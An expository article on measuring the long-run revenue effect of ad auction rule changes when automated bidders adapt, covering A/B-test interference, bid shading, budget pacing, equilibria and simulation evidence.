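# Measuring the long-run effect of a market rule change when automated bidders adapt

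## What is being estimated, and why a short experiment can miss it

Online platforms sell advertising space by auction and often change the auction rules, such as the minimum price or the formula for what the winner pays. The long-run effect of a change is the difference in revenue, or another outcome, between running the whole market under the new rule and running it under the old one, once bidders have finished adjusting. Platforms usually try to measure this effect with an experiment that applies the new rule to part of the market for a few weeks. The result can be misleading because bidders, which are now mostly software, keep adjusting after the experiment ends, and because the two parts of the market influence each other while it runs. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have developed several methods to address these problems. Most of the evidence comes from online advertising,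 though stock markets and ride-hailing raise similar difficulties.

### How ad auctions work

When someone opens a web page with room for an ad, the page sends a request to an ad exchange, a marketplace for such space. The exchange asks for bids from firms that act for advertisers, picks a winner and sets the price, and the winner's ad appears, all within milliseconds (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021, *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*). Each showing of an ad is called an impression, and in principle each impression has its own auction.

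In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so it does best to bid exactly what the impression is worth to it. Bidding more could only add wins that cost more than they are worth, and bidding less could only lose profitable ones. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Bidding full value would leave no profit, so bidders bid less than their value, which is called bid shading. How much to shade depends on what others are likely to bid, which makes choosing a bid much harder. Under either rule, the seller can set a reserve price (or floor) below which it will not sell.

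Few advertisers work out a bid for each auction themselves. According to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at Google, an advertiser usually states a goal, such as maximizing sales, and a constraint, such as a daily budget or a minimum return on spending. Software called an autobidder uses these and predictions of how likely the ad is to produce a click or a sale to set a bid for every auction, and it keeps adjusting its bids as results come in. After a rule change, the software can therefore revise its bids, and the advertiser may later change the goal or the budget, or spend its money elsewhere.

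### The experiment

In a randomised experiment, or A/B test, the platform picks some users, auctions or advertisers at random to face the new rule (the treatment group) and keeps the rest under the old one (the control group). The naive estimate is the difference in outcomes between the two groups. Because assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike.

A short experiment can miss how advertisers react to a rule change, whether it randomises users or auctions. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, point out that a test that randomises users cannot capture these reactions. A typical test that randomises auctions treats 1% of them or fewer, according to Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2019) in *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents*. In their example, an advertiser's cost per click rises by 10% in 1% of its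 auctions. Its average cost rises by about 0.1%, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation, so it has no reason to bid differently. The test then measures the new rule combined with the old bids. A simulation that applies the new rule to past bids has the same flaw.

Applying the new rule to all of an advertiser's auctions would give the advertiser a change to notice, but advertisers compete in overlapping sets of auctions, and a rule often has to apply to everyone in an auction or to no one. Alaei and colleagues also note that, in theory, if advertisers were fully rational and reacted to even the smallest change, a small test would be enough to work out their response to a full launch, but they do not think real advertisers can react this way, given the noise.

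### The target

Toulis and Parkes (2016), in *Long-term causal effects via behavioral game theory*, gave the platform's question a precise form. The platform will in the end choose one rule and apply it to everybody, so it needs to compare everybody under the new rule with everybody under the old one. Let Z be the assignment, the list that records which rule each bidder faces, with Z = **1** when all of them face the new rule and Z = **0** when none do. The causal effect at time t is then

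CE(t) = E[ R(α₁(t; **1**)) − R(α₀(t; **0**)) ].

Here α₁(t; **1**) is the share of bidders making each possible bid at time t when everyone faces the new rule, and α₀(t; **0**) is those shares when everyone faces the old rule. The function R turns the shares into revenue, and E is the average over chance. The long-run effect is CE(T), the same difference at a time T by which behaviour has settled. The platform should prefer the new rule if CE(T) is positive.

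The analyst has to fix T in advance. If bids are still drifting at T, CE(T) describes a temporary state and may be a poor guide to policy. A market full of autobidders may never settle, and *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) treats whether it does as a pressing open question. CE(T) also leaves out what the platform gains or loses before T, which may matter to a company that cannot afford a bad year.

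### Two inferences

The definition comes from the potential-outcomes framework in statistics, where a causal effect is the difference between what would happen under one assignment and what would happen under another. Only one of the two can actually happen. This is manageable in a drug trial because one patient's recovery seldom depends on which other patients took the drug. Each patient then has just two potential outcomes, with the drug and without it, and the average outcome among treated patients is a fair estimate of what would happen if everyone were treated. This step assumes no interference, meaning that no participant's treatment affects another participant's outcome, which is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). If there is interference, a bidder in a market of n bidders might act differently under each of the 2ⁿ possible assignments.

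The assumption that one bidder's assignment doesn't affect another's outcome is hard to defend in an auction, where each bid helps decide what other bidders win and pay. *Long-term Causal Effects of Interventions in Multiagent Economic Mechanisms* (Toulis and Parkes, 2015), an earlier version of the work, showed that averaging the behaviour seen in a test gives an unbiased estimate of long-run behaviour if each bidder's action depends only on its own assignment and never changes. Bidders break the first condition because the assignment of all bidders determines the competition each one faces, and the second because they adapt.

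Suppose the platform treats half the bidders and watches them until time t₀. It observes a partly treated market early on, while CE(T) compares a fully treated market with a fully untreated one at T. The control group doesn't show what a fully untreated market would look like, because its members have been competing with treated bidders. The platform therefore has to extrapolate across assignments, from a partly treated market to a fully treated one and a fully untreated one, and across time, from t₀ to T.

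Running an experiment for longer gives bidders time to adapt, but it doesn't stop treated and control bidders from affecting each other. Demiroglu (2026), in *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover?*, simulated small markets in which firms learn by trial and error how much to produce, subsidised half the firms, and measured profits more than 17,000 rounds later. Demiroglu also reran each market with every firm subsidised and with none. With four firms, the treated-minus-control difference was about 151 units of profit, while subsidising everyone raised a firm's profit by only 46. Subsidised firms produced more and pushed the market price down. They ended up about 101 units better off than they would have been with no policy, and their unsubsidised rivals about 50 worse off, so the treated-minus-control difference included the rivals' loss as well as the subsidised firms' gain.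 These were simple learners in a market without auctions, and the size of the gap is specific to that setting, but the mechanism requires only a shared price. Something similar can happen with reserve prices. *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (2016) gives a case in which they lower revenue when they apply to some bidders and raise it only when they apply to all.

### A gain that disappears

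The error across time is easiest to see in a market small enough to solve by hand, where the platform can switch everyone at once. Levin's *Notes on the Revenue Equivalence Theorem* works through an example with two bidders, whose values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. On average, the higher value is 2/3 and the lower is 1/3.

Under the second-price rule both bid their values. The winner pays the lower value, so revenue averages 1/3.

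Now the platform switches to first price, and at first nobody changes their bids. The winner pays its own bid, which is the higher value, and revenue averages 2/3, an apparent gain of 100%. A test on a small share of auctions would show the same gain if the bidders did not notice the change.

But the winner now pays its full value for the impression and makes no profit, so both bidders have reason to shade their bids below their values. Suppose the rival bids half its value, so that its bids spread evenly between 0 and 1/2. A bidder with value v that bids b, where b is at most 1/2, wins with probability 2b and makes v − b if it wins. Its expected profit is 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2. So if both bidders bid half their values, neither can gain by changing its bid. Expected revenue is then half the expected higher value, or 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, the same as under the old rule.

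In the notation above, CE(0) = 1/3 and CE(T) = 0. A test that stopped in between would report an effect that depends on when it stopped. If both bidders had lowered their bids to three quarters of their value by then, revenue would be 1/2 and the apparent gain would be 50%. Bidding half of value is also the best reply to a rival that still bids its full value, so a bidder that knew how its rival bids could make the whole adjustment in one step. Real bidders don't know this and have to learn over time how far to lower their bids.

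Something like this seems to have happened on a real exchange. Goke and colleagues studied publishers that moved from second-price to first-price auctions in four waves between 2017 and 2020. The average price of a sold impression jumped by 25% to 70% relative to publishers that had not switched. After the later switches, the increase tended to fade, though how clearly depends on the statistical specification. The researchers think bidders shaded too little at first and then learned.

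The long-run effect need not be exactly zero. Levin's result applies to bidders who maximise profit and draw their values from the same distribution. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, 2023) argues that bidding software more often maximises return on investment, which is profit divided by the price paid. In the paper's simulations, such bidders still learned to play an equilibrium, but the second-price auction earned more than the first-price one, especially when there were few competitors. If the paper is right about what the software maximises, a platform that switched to first price because of an early gain could eventually lose revenue. Toulis and Parkes describe the same danger for reserve prices, since raising the reserve may increase revenue until bidders lower their bids or move to another platform.

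### A loss that turns into a gain

A short test can also lead a platform to reject a good rule. Suppose the same two bidders have settled on bidding half their value in the first-price auction, and the platform introduces a reserve price of 1/2. No bid is above 1/2, so if the bidders don't change their bids, almost nothing sells and revenue drops from 1/3 to zero.

Once the bidders understand the reserve, those with values above 1/2 have reason to bid at least 1/2. In the new equilibrium they bid v/2 + 1/(8v), which rises from 1/2 for the lowest participating value to 5/8 for the highest. The impression goes unsold a quarter of the time, when both values are below 1/2, but average revenue is 5/12, a quarter more than before. The effect on average revenue is therefore −1/3 in the short run and +1/12 in the long run.

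*357 Lecture 8*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of the same reserve in a second-price auction. A quarter of the time, neither value reaches 1/2 and revenue is zero. Half the time, exactly one does and the winner pays 1/2. In the remaining quarter, both do and the price averages 2/3. Expected revenue is again 5/12, but truthful bids are still optimal, so nobody has to adjust and the gain appears on the first day. The same reserve, with the same long-run effect, would therefore pass a short test under one payment rule and fail it under the other.

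This agrees with the auction theorist Li, who advised publishers in the trade publication AdExchanger not to A/B test floors in first-price auctions, because buyers who are unaware of the change will not adapt in the short term. That advice may be too broad. *Reserve Price Optimization for First Price Auctions* (2020) notes that exchanges normally send the reserve to bidders with the bid request, so software that uses it can respond immediately, while other adjustments take longer. Whether a floor looks good or bad in its first week therefore depends on how the bidding software works.

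*The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2014) describes a related problem that Google faced in 2002. Google's search auction charged each advertiser the bid of the one ranked just below. The company considered replacing it with a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which each winner pays for the harm its presence does to the other bidders. In theory, the two auctions earn about the same revenue in equilibrium. But for any given set of bids, the VCG auction charges no more than the old rule and often less, so advertisers would have had to raise their bids above their usual levels. Google shelved the idea partly for this reason, and also because its engineers were busy with a fast-growing business and the new auction would have been hard to explain to advertisers. In late 2012 it launched a version for ads on other websites, which Varian and Harris thought was working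 well.

Users adapt too. Hohnhold and colleagues report that Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and that this helped the business because people's willingness to click depends on the quality of the ads they have seen before. They warn that short tests can seem to support showing more ads.

### What each method takes for granted

Every method for estimating CE(T) needs an assumption for at least one of the two inferences, across assignments and across time. Researchers who run longer experiments can watch bidders adapt, but they still have to assume that a partly treated market behaves like a fully treated one. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in the treatment group with the change in the control group. Toulis and Parkes point out that it relies on a single strong assumption for both inferences, that the effects of the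 rule and of time add up. With a structural auction model, economists infer bidders' values from their bids and then compute the equilibrium under the new rule. They assume that the rule does not change those values, which covers assignments, and that the observed bids were already in equilibrium, which covers time. Models of learning bidders drop the equilibrium assumption and describe how bidders adjust, but they work across assignments only if bidders' values, or their ways of learning, stay the same whoever faces the new rule. General-equilibrium methods rely on the assumption that participants affect one another only through market prices for the inference across assignments, and on the assumption that the market was already in equilibrium at the observed prices for the inference across time.

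## How automated bidders adapt and whether they settle

Bidding adjusts to a rule change at several speeds. The software that keeps an advertiser within its budget changes bids within minutes or hours. The models that predict what an impression is worth, or how far to shade a bid, may take days or weeks to adjust because they need fresh data. The people who set budgets and targets may take months to change them or to move to another platform. These times are rough estimates because companies seldom publish their schedules. A test of a few weeks gives the budget software ample time to adjust, but it can easily end before advertisers have reviewed their budgets.

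### Keeping to a budget

An autobidder with a budget usually multiplies the value of every impression by the same number, the pacing multiplier, and bids the result. The input to the update is what the autobidder has been paying, and the output is a new multiplier. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a simple version, due to Balseiro and Gur, for an advertiser that wants the most value net of payments from N second-price auctions with a total budget B. In auction t it bids

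b_t = v_t / (1 + λ_t),

where v_t is the value of the impression and λ_t measures how scarce the advertiser's money is. The multiplier is therefore 1/(1 + λ_t). After the auction the software sets

λ_{t+1} = max( λ_t + η(p_t − B/N), 0 ).

Here p_t is the payment (zero after a loss), B/N is the average payment the advertiser can afford, and η is a step size, usually about 1/√N. Paying more than B/N raises λ and lowers the next bid, and paying less does the opposite.

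For example, an advertiser might have $100 to spend over 100 auctions, so it can spend an average of $1 per auction and η is 0.1. Each impression is worth $2.90 to it, and the highest rival bid is always $2.

| Auction | λ | Bid | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | $2.90 | $2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | $2.64 | $2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | $2.42 | $2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | $2.23 | $2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | $2.07 | $2 |
| 6 | 0.5 | $1.93 | $0 |
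| 7 | 0.4 | $2.07 | $2 |

From auction 5 on, the advertiser wins every other auction and spends $1 per auction on average, which is its target.

Suppose the platform introduces a reserve price of $2.50 just before auction 7. The next three bids, $2.07, $2.23 and $2.42, fall below it, so spending drops to zero. Each loss lowers λ and raises the next bid, and the fourth bid, $2.64, wins at a price of $2.50. After that the advertiser wins two auctions in every five, and its average spending returns to $1 per auction. The reserve reduces the platform's revenue at first and then makes no difference to what this advertiser spends, though the advertiser's $100 now buys 40 impressions instead of 50. As long as a budget binds, long-run spending equals the budget, whatever the price of an impression.

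Real systems are more elaborate. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) lists several methods that companies commonly use, including feedback controllers like those in industrial machinery. Such a controller compares actual with planned spending and corrects the bid in proportion to the gap. The guide gives examples with a separate spending target for every 15 minutes.

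### Meeting a return target

Many advertisers state a return target, such as a maximum average cost per sale. Rescaling the values so that the target equals 1 turns this into a simple constraint: total payments must not exceed total value. An advertiser that wants as much value as possible under this constraint should bid

b_t = (1 + 1/λ_t) v_t,

where λ_t now measures how tight the target is. A gradient update like the one for budgets is

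λ_{t+1} = λ_t − η(x_t v_t − p_t),

where x_t is 1 after a win and 0 after a loss, and the software keeps λ above some small positive number. The input is the surplus of value over payment. A surplus lowers λ and raises the multiplier, and a deficit does the reverse.

The multiplier is always above 1, so the advertiser bids more than an impression is worth to it. It can do this because the target applies to the average, and the surplus from cheap impressions can pay for expensive ones. Suppose two types of impression arrive in equal numbers. Each is worth $10 to the advertiser, and the highest rival bids are $5 for one type and $14 for the other. With a multiplier above 1.4, the advertiser wins both and gets $20 of value for $19.

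A reserve on one type of impression can change who wins another type. If the platform sets a reserve of $7 on the cheap type, the same pair costs the advertiser $21, which breaks its target. Its multiplier falls until it hovers around 1.4, where the advertiser wins the expensive type only some of the time. It just meets its target when it wins three quarters of them, because it then pays $17.50 for $17.50 of value. Its spending per pair rises from $19 to $21, then falls to $17.50. The platform does not necessarily lose the difference, because the rival wins the remaining quarter and pays about $14 for each. But that price may break the rival's own target, and then the rival has to adjust too.

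### Retraining the models

In a first-price auction, scaling all values by one number is no longer the best strategy. A bidder with value v should choose the bid b that maximises (v − b) times the probability of winning with b, which depends on the competition. The bidder estimates this probability from records of past bids and their outcomes, then uses each new estimate to update its shading rule. One round of retraining may not be enough, because each bidder's records describe rivals who are about to change their own bids. This may partly explain why price increases took so long to fade on the exchange that Goke and colleagues studied.

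How fast bidders learn depends partly on what the exchange reveals. Researchers measure learning by regret, which is how much better a bidder would have done with the best fixed bid, or the best fixed rule for turning values into bids, chosen in hindsight. Aggarwal and colleagues report that a bidder with a budget and a return target can keep its total regret over N first-price auctions to roughly √N if it learns the highest competing bid after each auction. If it learns only its own result, regret must grow at least as fast as N^(2/3). Leaving constants aside, average regret per auction falls to 1% after about 10,000 auctions in the first case and about a million in the second. The market may therefore adapt to a new rule much sooner if the exchange publishes winning bids.

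The value v in all these formulas is itself a prediction, for example the chance of a sale multiplied by what a sale is worth. Models make this prediction from features of the user and the page and from past clicks and sales, and retraining the models updates it. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, these models tend to be stable and can draw on data from long periods and many advertisers. A rule change affects them indirectly, by changing which impressions an advertiser wins. Bichler and colleagues point out that a bidder that loses an impression doesn't find out whether its ad would have led to a click. If a new rule gives an advertiser types of impression that it rarely won before, its model starts with little data about them.

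### Changing budgets and targets

People at the advertiser review reports of sales and costs, then decide whether to change the budget or target or stop advertising. No equation describes this step well, but it can affect the result more than the other steps. In the budget example above, the reserve raised the advertiser's cost per impression from $2 to $2.50 but left its spending unchanged. If the advertiser then cuts its budget by a fifth because the ads have become less worthwhile, the platform loses a fifth of its revenue from that advertiser. A test that ended before the cut would have shown no loss.

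Most mathematical models of autobidding treat budgets and targets as fixed. In these models, a market counts as settled once the bidding software has settled, even though advertisers may still change their budgets and targets.

### A settled market, condition by condition

Li and Tang (2024), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, define such a settled state for bidders with return targets in second-price auctions. Bidder i has a value v_ij for impression j and a multiplier k_i between 1 and a cap A, and it bids k_i v_ij. Let x_ij be the share of impression j that bidder i wins, and p_j the price. An auto-bidding equilibrium is a set of multipliers and shares that meets five conditions:

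1. Only the highest bidders win. If x_ij > 0, then k_i v_ij is the highest bid for impression j.
2. The winner pays the second price. If x_ij > 0, then p_j is the highest bid for impression j among the other bidders.
3. Every impression sells in full, so the shares x_ij add up to 1 for each j.
4. Every bidder meets its target: Σ_j x_ij p_j ≤ Σ_j x_ij v_ij.
5. Nobody holds back. Unless k_i is at the cap A, bidder i's total payments equal its total value.

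The last condition replaces the usual requirement that each bidder do the best it can against the others. A bidder with slack could raise its multiplier and win more, so in a settled market each bidder either has no slack or has reached the cap. The multiplier also sets the most a bidder will pay at the margin, so a bidder with k_i = 2 will pay up to twice an impression's value.

The shares can be fractions because bidders often end up tied, like the advertiser above that won three quarters of the expensive impressions. Li and Tang give an example where no set of multipliers is a best response for every bidder at once, however the auction breaks ties. Allowing fractional shares solves this. In practice, the multipliers of tied bidders would keep moving slightly above and below the tie.

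The version for budgets is similar. Liu (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability of Pacing and Throttling Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions*, uses multipliers between 0 and 1 and requires each bidder to stay within its budget and to have a multiplier of 1 if any budget is left over.

Li and Tang prove that an auto-bidding equilibrium always exists, including in markets with reserve prices. This is hard to prove because a small change in a multiplier can move a whole impression from one bidder to another. Aggarwal and colleagues explain that the proof follows one that Conitzer and others devised for budgets. The proof replaces the market with a series of smoothed versions, each of which has an equilibrium, and shows that these equilibria approach an equilibrium of the original market. So both before and after a rule change, there is at least one state in which the software could settle.

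### More than one resting point

A market may have several such states, and they can differ a lot. Li and Tang give an example with two bidders and two impressions. Bidder 1 values the impressions at 2 and 1, and bidder 2 values them at 1 and 2. In one equilibrium, both multipliers are 2. Each bidder wins the impression it prefers and pays 2 for it, so revenue is 4. In another, bidder 1 has a multiplier of at least 2 and bidder 2 has a multiplier of 1. Bidder 1 wins both impressions at prices of 1 and 2, so revenue is 3, which exactly equals bidder 1's total value. In a third, the roles are reversed and bidder 2 wins both.

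The equal split doesn't last under the update rule above. If bidder 1's multiplier drifts up to 2.2, bidder 2 pays 2.2 for an impression worth 2 and lowers its own multiplier, say to 1.8. Bidder 1 then pays only 1.8, which is less than the value it receives, so it raises its multiplier further. The gap grows until bidder 1 wins every impression. Li and Tang compare this to a price war, in which the bidder that gives up first loses its share of the market.

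They also computed equilibria for markets they generated at random in several ways. The gap between an advertiser's best and worst equilibrium was often large, and it was fairly common for an advertiser to win nothing in one equilibrium and a lot in another. The gap seemed to shrink in markets with more competition. But in large, realistic markets, small changes in the values could greatly change the outcome. Li and Tang found that A/B tests in second-price markets give biased results as well.

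Li and Tang constructed a market in which an advertiser wins more when it insists on a higher return, although it should normally expect to win less. This advertiser, A, shares an impression with B, and two other bidders, C and D, compete elsewhere.

When A demands a higher return, its current payments are too high to meet the new target, so it lowers its multiplier. B would overspend if it won the whole shared impression, so it lowers its multiplier too, and then C does the same. Their lower bids reduce what D pays, and D uses the savings to bid more. This raises the prices B and C pay in other auctions, so C has to give B part of an impression on which they are tied, and B has to give A part of the shared impression. D and B later take a little back, but A still ends up with more than it started with.

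A forecast that predicts each advertiser's response separately would get the direction of A's result wrong. The people behind A could also wrongly conclude from their data that the stricter target brought more sales.

Unlike second-price auctions, first-price auctions have a unique outcome in this model. Winners pay their own bids, so a return target limits each bid to the impression's rescaled value. The bidder with the highest rescaled value wins and pays that amount, and a stricter target never brings a bidder more value. In the market with two bidders and two impressions, first-price revenue is 2 + 2 = 4. Switching from second price to first price would raise revenue by 1 if one bidder had been winning both impressions, and would leave it unchanged if the bidders had been splitting them.

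### Whether bidders get there

Automated bidders may never reach an equilibrium even when one exists. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (2024) studies bidders that continuously adjust their multipliers to meet return targets. With two bidders, the market always converges to an equilibrium, though which one may depend on the starting multipliers. The proof uses the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, which limits how a system with two changing quantities can behave. That limit doesn't hold for three bidders, and the paper constructs a three-bidder market in which the multipliers cycle forever. With more bidders, autobidding markets can simulate any linear dynamical system and any circuit of logic gates.

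The bidding dynamics may also be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grow until long-range prediction becomes impossible. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* considers this possibility for bidders with fixed return targets in second-price auctions. The paper also notes that a reserve price works like an extra bidder that always bids the reserve. Adding a reserve therefore changes the dynamics much as a new competitor would, and there is no general reason to expect a stable market to stay stable.

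Aggarwal and colleagues cite two more encouraging results. Balseiro and Gur proved that budget-paced bidders in second-price auctions converge to a unique equilibrium if their spending responds to the multipliers in a sufficiently regular way. Gaitonde and others showed that budget pacing achieves at least half of the best possible liquid welfare, a measure of the value created that counts each advertiser's share only up to its budget. That guarantee holds even if the market doesn't settle, but a factor of two is of little help to a platform trying to detect a change of a few percent.

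Li and Tang show that finding even an approximate auto-bidding equilibrium is PPAD-hard, which is another reason to doubt that automated bidders settle. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding it. The proof builds logic gates out of bidders. For example, one bidder wins three impressions worth 1/3 each, at prices that depend on three rivals' multipliers. It can use what it saves on these to buy a fourth impression, worth 1/2 to it, at a reserve price of 1.

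If the first three impressions cost more than 1/2 in total, the bidder can't afford all of the fourth, and its multiplier stays at or below 2. If they cost less, it has value left over and raises its multiplier to 4 to compete for a fifth. The bidder therefore acts as a logic gate: high multipliers among its rivals lead to a low multiplier of its own, and vice versa. Because its multiplier sets the prices that other bidders pay, such gates can be connected to form any circuit. Finding an equilibrium means finding a consistent state for the whole circuit.

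The bidders' updates are a kind of algorithm, so if no fast algorithm exists for finding an equilibrium, no practical update rule can bring every market to equilibrium quickly.

Recent work has strengthened these results. For budgets, Chen and Li proved that finding an approximate equilibrium is hard even if a bidder may hold back its bids while leaving up to a third of its budget unspent. Liu extended this to any fixed fraction below the whole budget. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) showed that finding an equilibrium even slightly more efficient than the worst one is NP-hard, so a fast method would also solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable.

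These results all describe worst cases, and real advertisers are unlikely to form logic circuits. *GSP Autobidding Equilibria with Few Advertisers or Slots* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact method for sponsored product auctions that runs in polynomial time if the number of advertisers or of display slots is fixed. But the exponent grows with the cube of the number of advertisers, so the method is far from practical for a large exchange. Liu also mentions work by Chen, Morgenstern and Yang, who found that equilibria are easier to compute and bidders do converge when values are spread out smoothly. Large ad markets may be closer to that case, though this is an empirical question.

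### What happens in simulations

Bichler and colleagues simulated repeated auctions among three learning bidders that maximised return on investment. Values and bids could take 21 levels between 0 and 1, and the reserve price was 0.05. The bidders used three standard learning methods that try different bids and gradually favour those that have performed well. Each simulation lasted 10 million rounds, and the researchers repeated it 10 times.

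The bids came close to equilibrium even when the bidders used different methods, and first-price revenue was lower because the equilibrium bids are low. With three bidders, values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a negligible reserve, bidders following the paper's formula bid half their value, while profit-maximising bidders would bid two thirds. The highest of the three values averages 3/4, so first-price revenue averages 3/8, a quarter less than the 1/2 that a second-price auction earns.

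These bidders knew their values, had no budgets to pace, and faced a market that never changed, so the number of rounds they needed is a poor guide to how many days a real market would need.

Other learners have settled at lower prices. Bichler and colleagues describe simulations by Banchio and Skrzypacz in which bidders used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action will earn. In first-price auctions, the bidders learned to bid low and kept doing so, as if they had agreed not to compete, which economists call tacit collusion. Nobody had programmed them to do this. It did not happen in second-price auctions, and telling bidders the winning bid after each auction made first-price auctions more competitive.

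Automated bidders may bid low because they have learned to punish rivals who bid more, or because they have experimented too little to discover that a higher bid would be more profitable. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) reviews work showing that the second cause can keep bids low. The difference matters for forecasting because bidders that have experimented too little may start to compete again once a rule change forces them to experiment.

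Rawat's own simulations varied many features of the market at once. In the two experiments with budget pacing, 2 or 4 advertisers took part in 1,000 auctions a day for 100 simulated days. Advertisers got new budgets each day, but their multipliers carried over. Each experiment varied six features and ran all 64 combinations eight times. Five of the features were common to both experiments, including the auction format, the number of bidders, the size of the budgets and the reserve price. The sixth was the bidders' objective in the experiment with the gradient-type update, and how aggressively the controllers reacted in the experiment with feedback controllers. Separate experiments used learning bidders without budgets. The table gives some of the effects on revenue as percentages of the mean.

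| Bidding software | Runs | Largest effect | First price compared with second price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, constant values | 1,024 | 4 bidders, not 2: +21% | no clear difference |
| Learning with a linear model of payoffs | 768 | 4 bidders, not 2: +57% | −21% |
| Budget pacing, gradient-type update | 512 | budgets four times as large: +94% | +9% |
| Budget pacing, feedback controller | 512 | budgets four times as large: +72% | +25% |

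In the experiment with the gradient-type update, changing what the bidders maximised shifted revenue by another 67%. Budgets, including their interactions with other features, accounted for 54% of the variation in revenue, and auction format for less than 4%. These shares depend on the ranges Rawat chose. Budgets varied fourfold, which is a very large difference. The reserve price also had little effect, but it was so low compared with typical values that it would rarely have mattered.

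Even so, the comparison suggests that if advertisers change their budgets during a test, whether in response to the new format or for an unrelated reason, the resulting change in revenue could easily hide the format's own effect. That effect also depended on budgets. With feedback controllers, first price earned about 1,700 more per simulated day than second price when budgets were large, but only about 130 more when they were small.

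Whether the switch raises or lowers revenue also depends on the bidding software. The same switch lowered revenue by a fifth with one kind of learner and raised it by up to a quarter with budget pacing. Tuning mattered much less. Making the feedback controllers ten times as aggressive barely changed revenue. This suggests that an analyst may need to know what kind of software bidders use and what it maximises, but not its exact settings.

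In one Q-learning experiment, the comparison between auction formats depended on the averaging period. Over the last 1,000 auctions, first price earned 0.432 on average and second price 0.486. Over the whole run, including the learning phase, first price earned 0.546 and second price 0.521, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A platform that averaged over the whole run would have missed the long-run loss from using first price.

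Rawat also found that bids under budget pacing showed almost no trend from one simulated day to the next. This is some evidence that small, noisy markets settle, but a test for a trend would not detect a cycle.

### The long-run effect when nothing settles

If behaviour cycles, CE(T) depends on where in the cycle T happens to fall. A natural replacement is the average over a long period of length L after the initial adjustment:

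(1/L) × [ CE(T + 1) + CE(T + 2) + … + CE(T + L) ].

L should cover many full cycles, so that adding another week hardly changes the result. A two-week test in a market whose revenue rises and falls over six weeks could measure the new rule near a peak and the old one near a trough, and random assignment would not correct for this.

If the outcome depends on the starting point, the rule change has no single effect, but a range can be reported. The low end is the lowest settled revenue under the new rule minus the highest under the old one, and the high end is the highest under the new rule minus the lowest under the old one. In the market with two bidders and two impressions, the effect of switching to first price ranges from 0 to 1. In a large market, these ends may be impossible to compute. Li and Tang show that it is hard to find the equilibrium with the highest revenue, even approximately,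 and Anagnostides and colleagues prove a similar result for bidders that only meet their targets on average over time.

A range may also include states the market would never stay in. The equal split is an equilibrium, but the slightest difference between the bidders destroys it, so an effect of 1 is much more likely than an effect of 0. A platform deciding whether to launch a rule can ask more narrowly what would happen starting from today's budgets, targets and multipliers. This question usually has a more definite answer, though the answer may not hold a year later.

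Because the outcome depends on the starting point, a platform may also be unable to undo a trial. Suppose bidder 1 has been winning both impressions under second price, and the platform tries first price for a month. Each bidder then wins the impression it prefers, with a multiplier of 1. When the platform switches back, each bidder pays only 1 for an impression worth 2 to it, so both raise their multipliers. A small difference between them decides which one ends up winning both impressions, and it may now be bidder 2. Revenue starts at 2, climbs towards 4 and then falls back to 3.

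## Bias from auctions, budgets and training data shared between test groups

A test could give biased results even if bidders settled quickly, because its treatment and control groups share a market. Treated and untreated bidders may compete in the same auction, an advertiser may pay for both groups' impressions from one budget, and bidding software may learn from both groups' results. A design that removes one of these kinds of interference may not remove the others.

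### Treated and untreated bidders in one auction

*Randomization and The Pernicious Effects of Limited Budgets on Auction Experiments* (Basse, Azari Soufiani and Lambert, 2016) compares two ways of forming test groups. Under query randomisation, the platform randomly assigns each query (a request for an ad) to treatment or control, so every bidder in that auction faces the same rule. Under (query, advertiser) randomisation, it randomly assigns each advertiser separately in each query, so bidders under different rules can compete for the same impression.

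Basse and colleagues assume that bidders don't know who their rivals are, so a bid depends only on the bidder's own assignment. But the amount a bidder pays depends on every bidder's assignment. In one of their examples, three bidders in a first-price auction would bid 5, 4 and 3 under the new rule and 2, 4 and 1 under the old. If the platform applies the new rule only to the second bidder, that bidder wins and pays 4. If it applies the new rule to the first bidder too, the second loses and pays nothing, even though its assignment and bid haven't changed.

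The error can be several times as large as the effect. Suppose four identical bidders each bid 6 under the new rule and 5 under the old, again in a first-price auction. Switching everyone raises revenue by 1 per auction, and query randomisation measures this increase correctly. Under (query, advertiser) randomisation with equal odds, a treated bidder wins unless all four bidders are in the control group, which happens in one auction out of 16. Treated bidders then pay about 5.6 per auction on average and control bidders about 0.3. The new rule therefore appears to add 5.3 per auction, or 10.6 if each half of the bidders is scaled up to a full market.

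In the paper's simulations, three advertisers competed in 90 to 150 auctions, and each could enter only a third or two thirds of them. The bias was close to zero under query randomisation but reached 1.5 times the true effect under (query, advertiser) randomisation, where the estimate's variance was also six times as high in some settings.

Platforms sometimes mix test groups in the same auctions because they want to include only some advertisers, perhaps to avoid revealing a change that may never launch. Advertisers also have trouble keeping groups separate when they test their own bidding software. *SERP Interference Network and Its Applications in Search Advertising* (2025) describes splitting an advertiser's products between two bidding algorithms, which can put products from both groups in the same row of shopping ads.

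Randomising queries gives a cleaner comparison than randomising bidders. But bidders are more likely to react to a rule that applies to all their auctions, which is another reason to randomise bidders.

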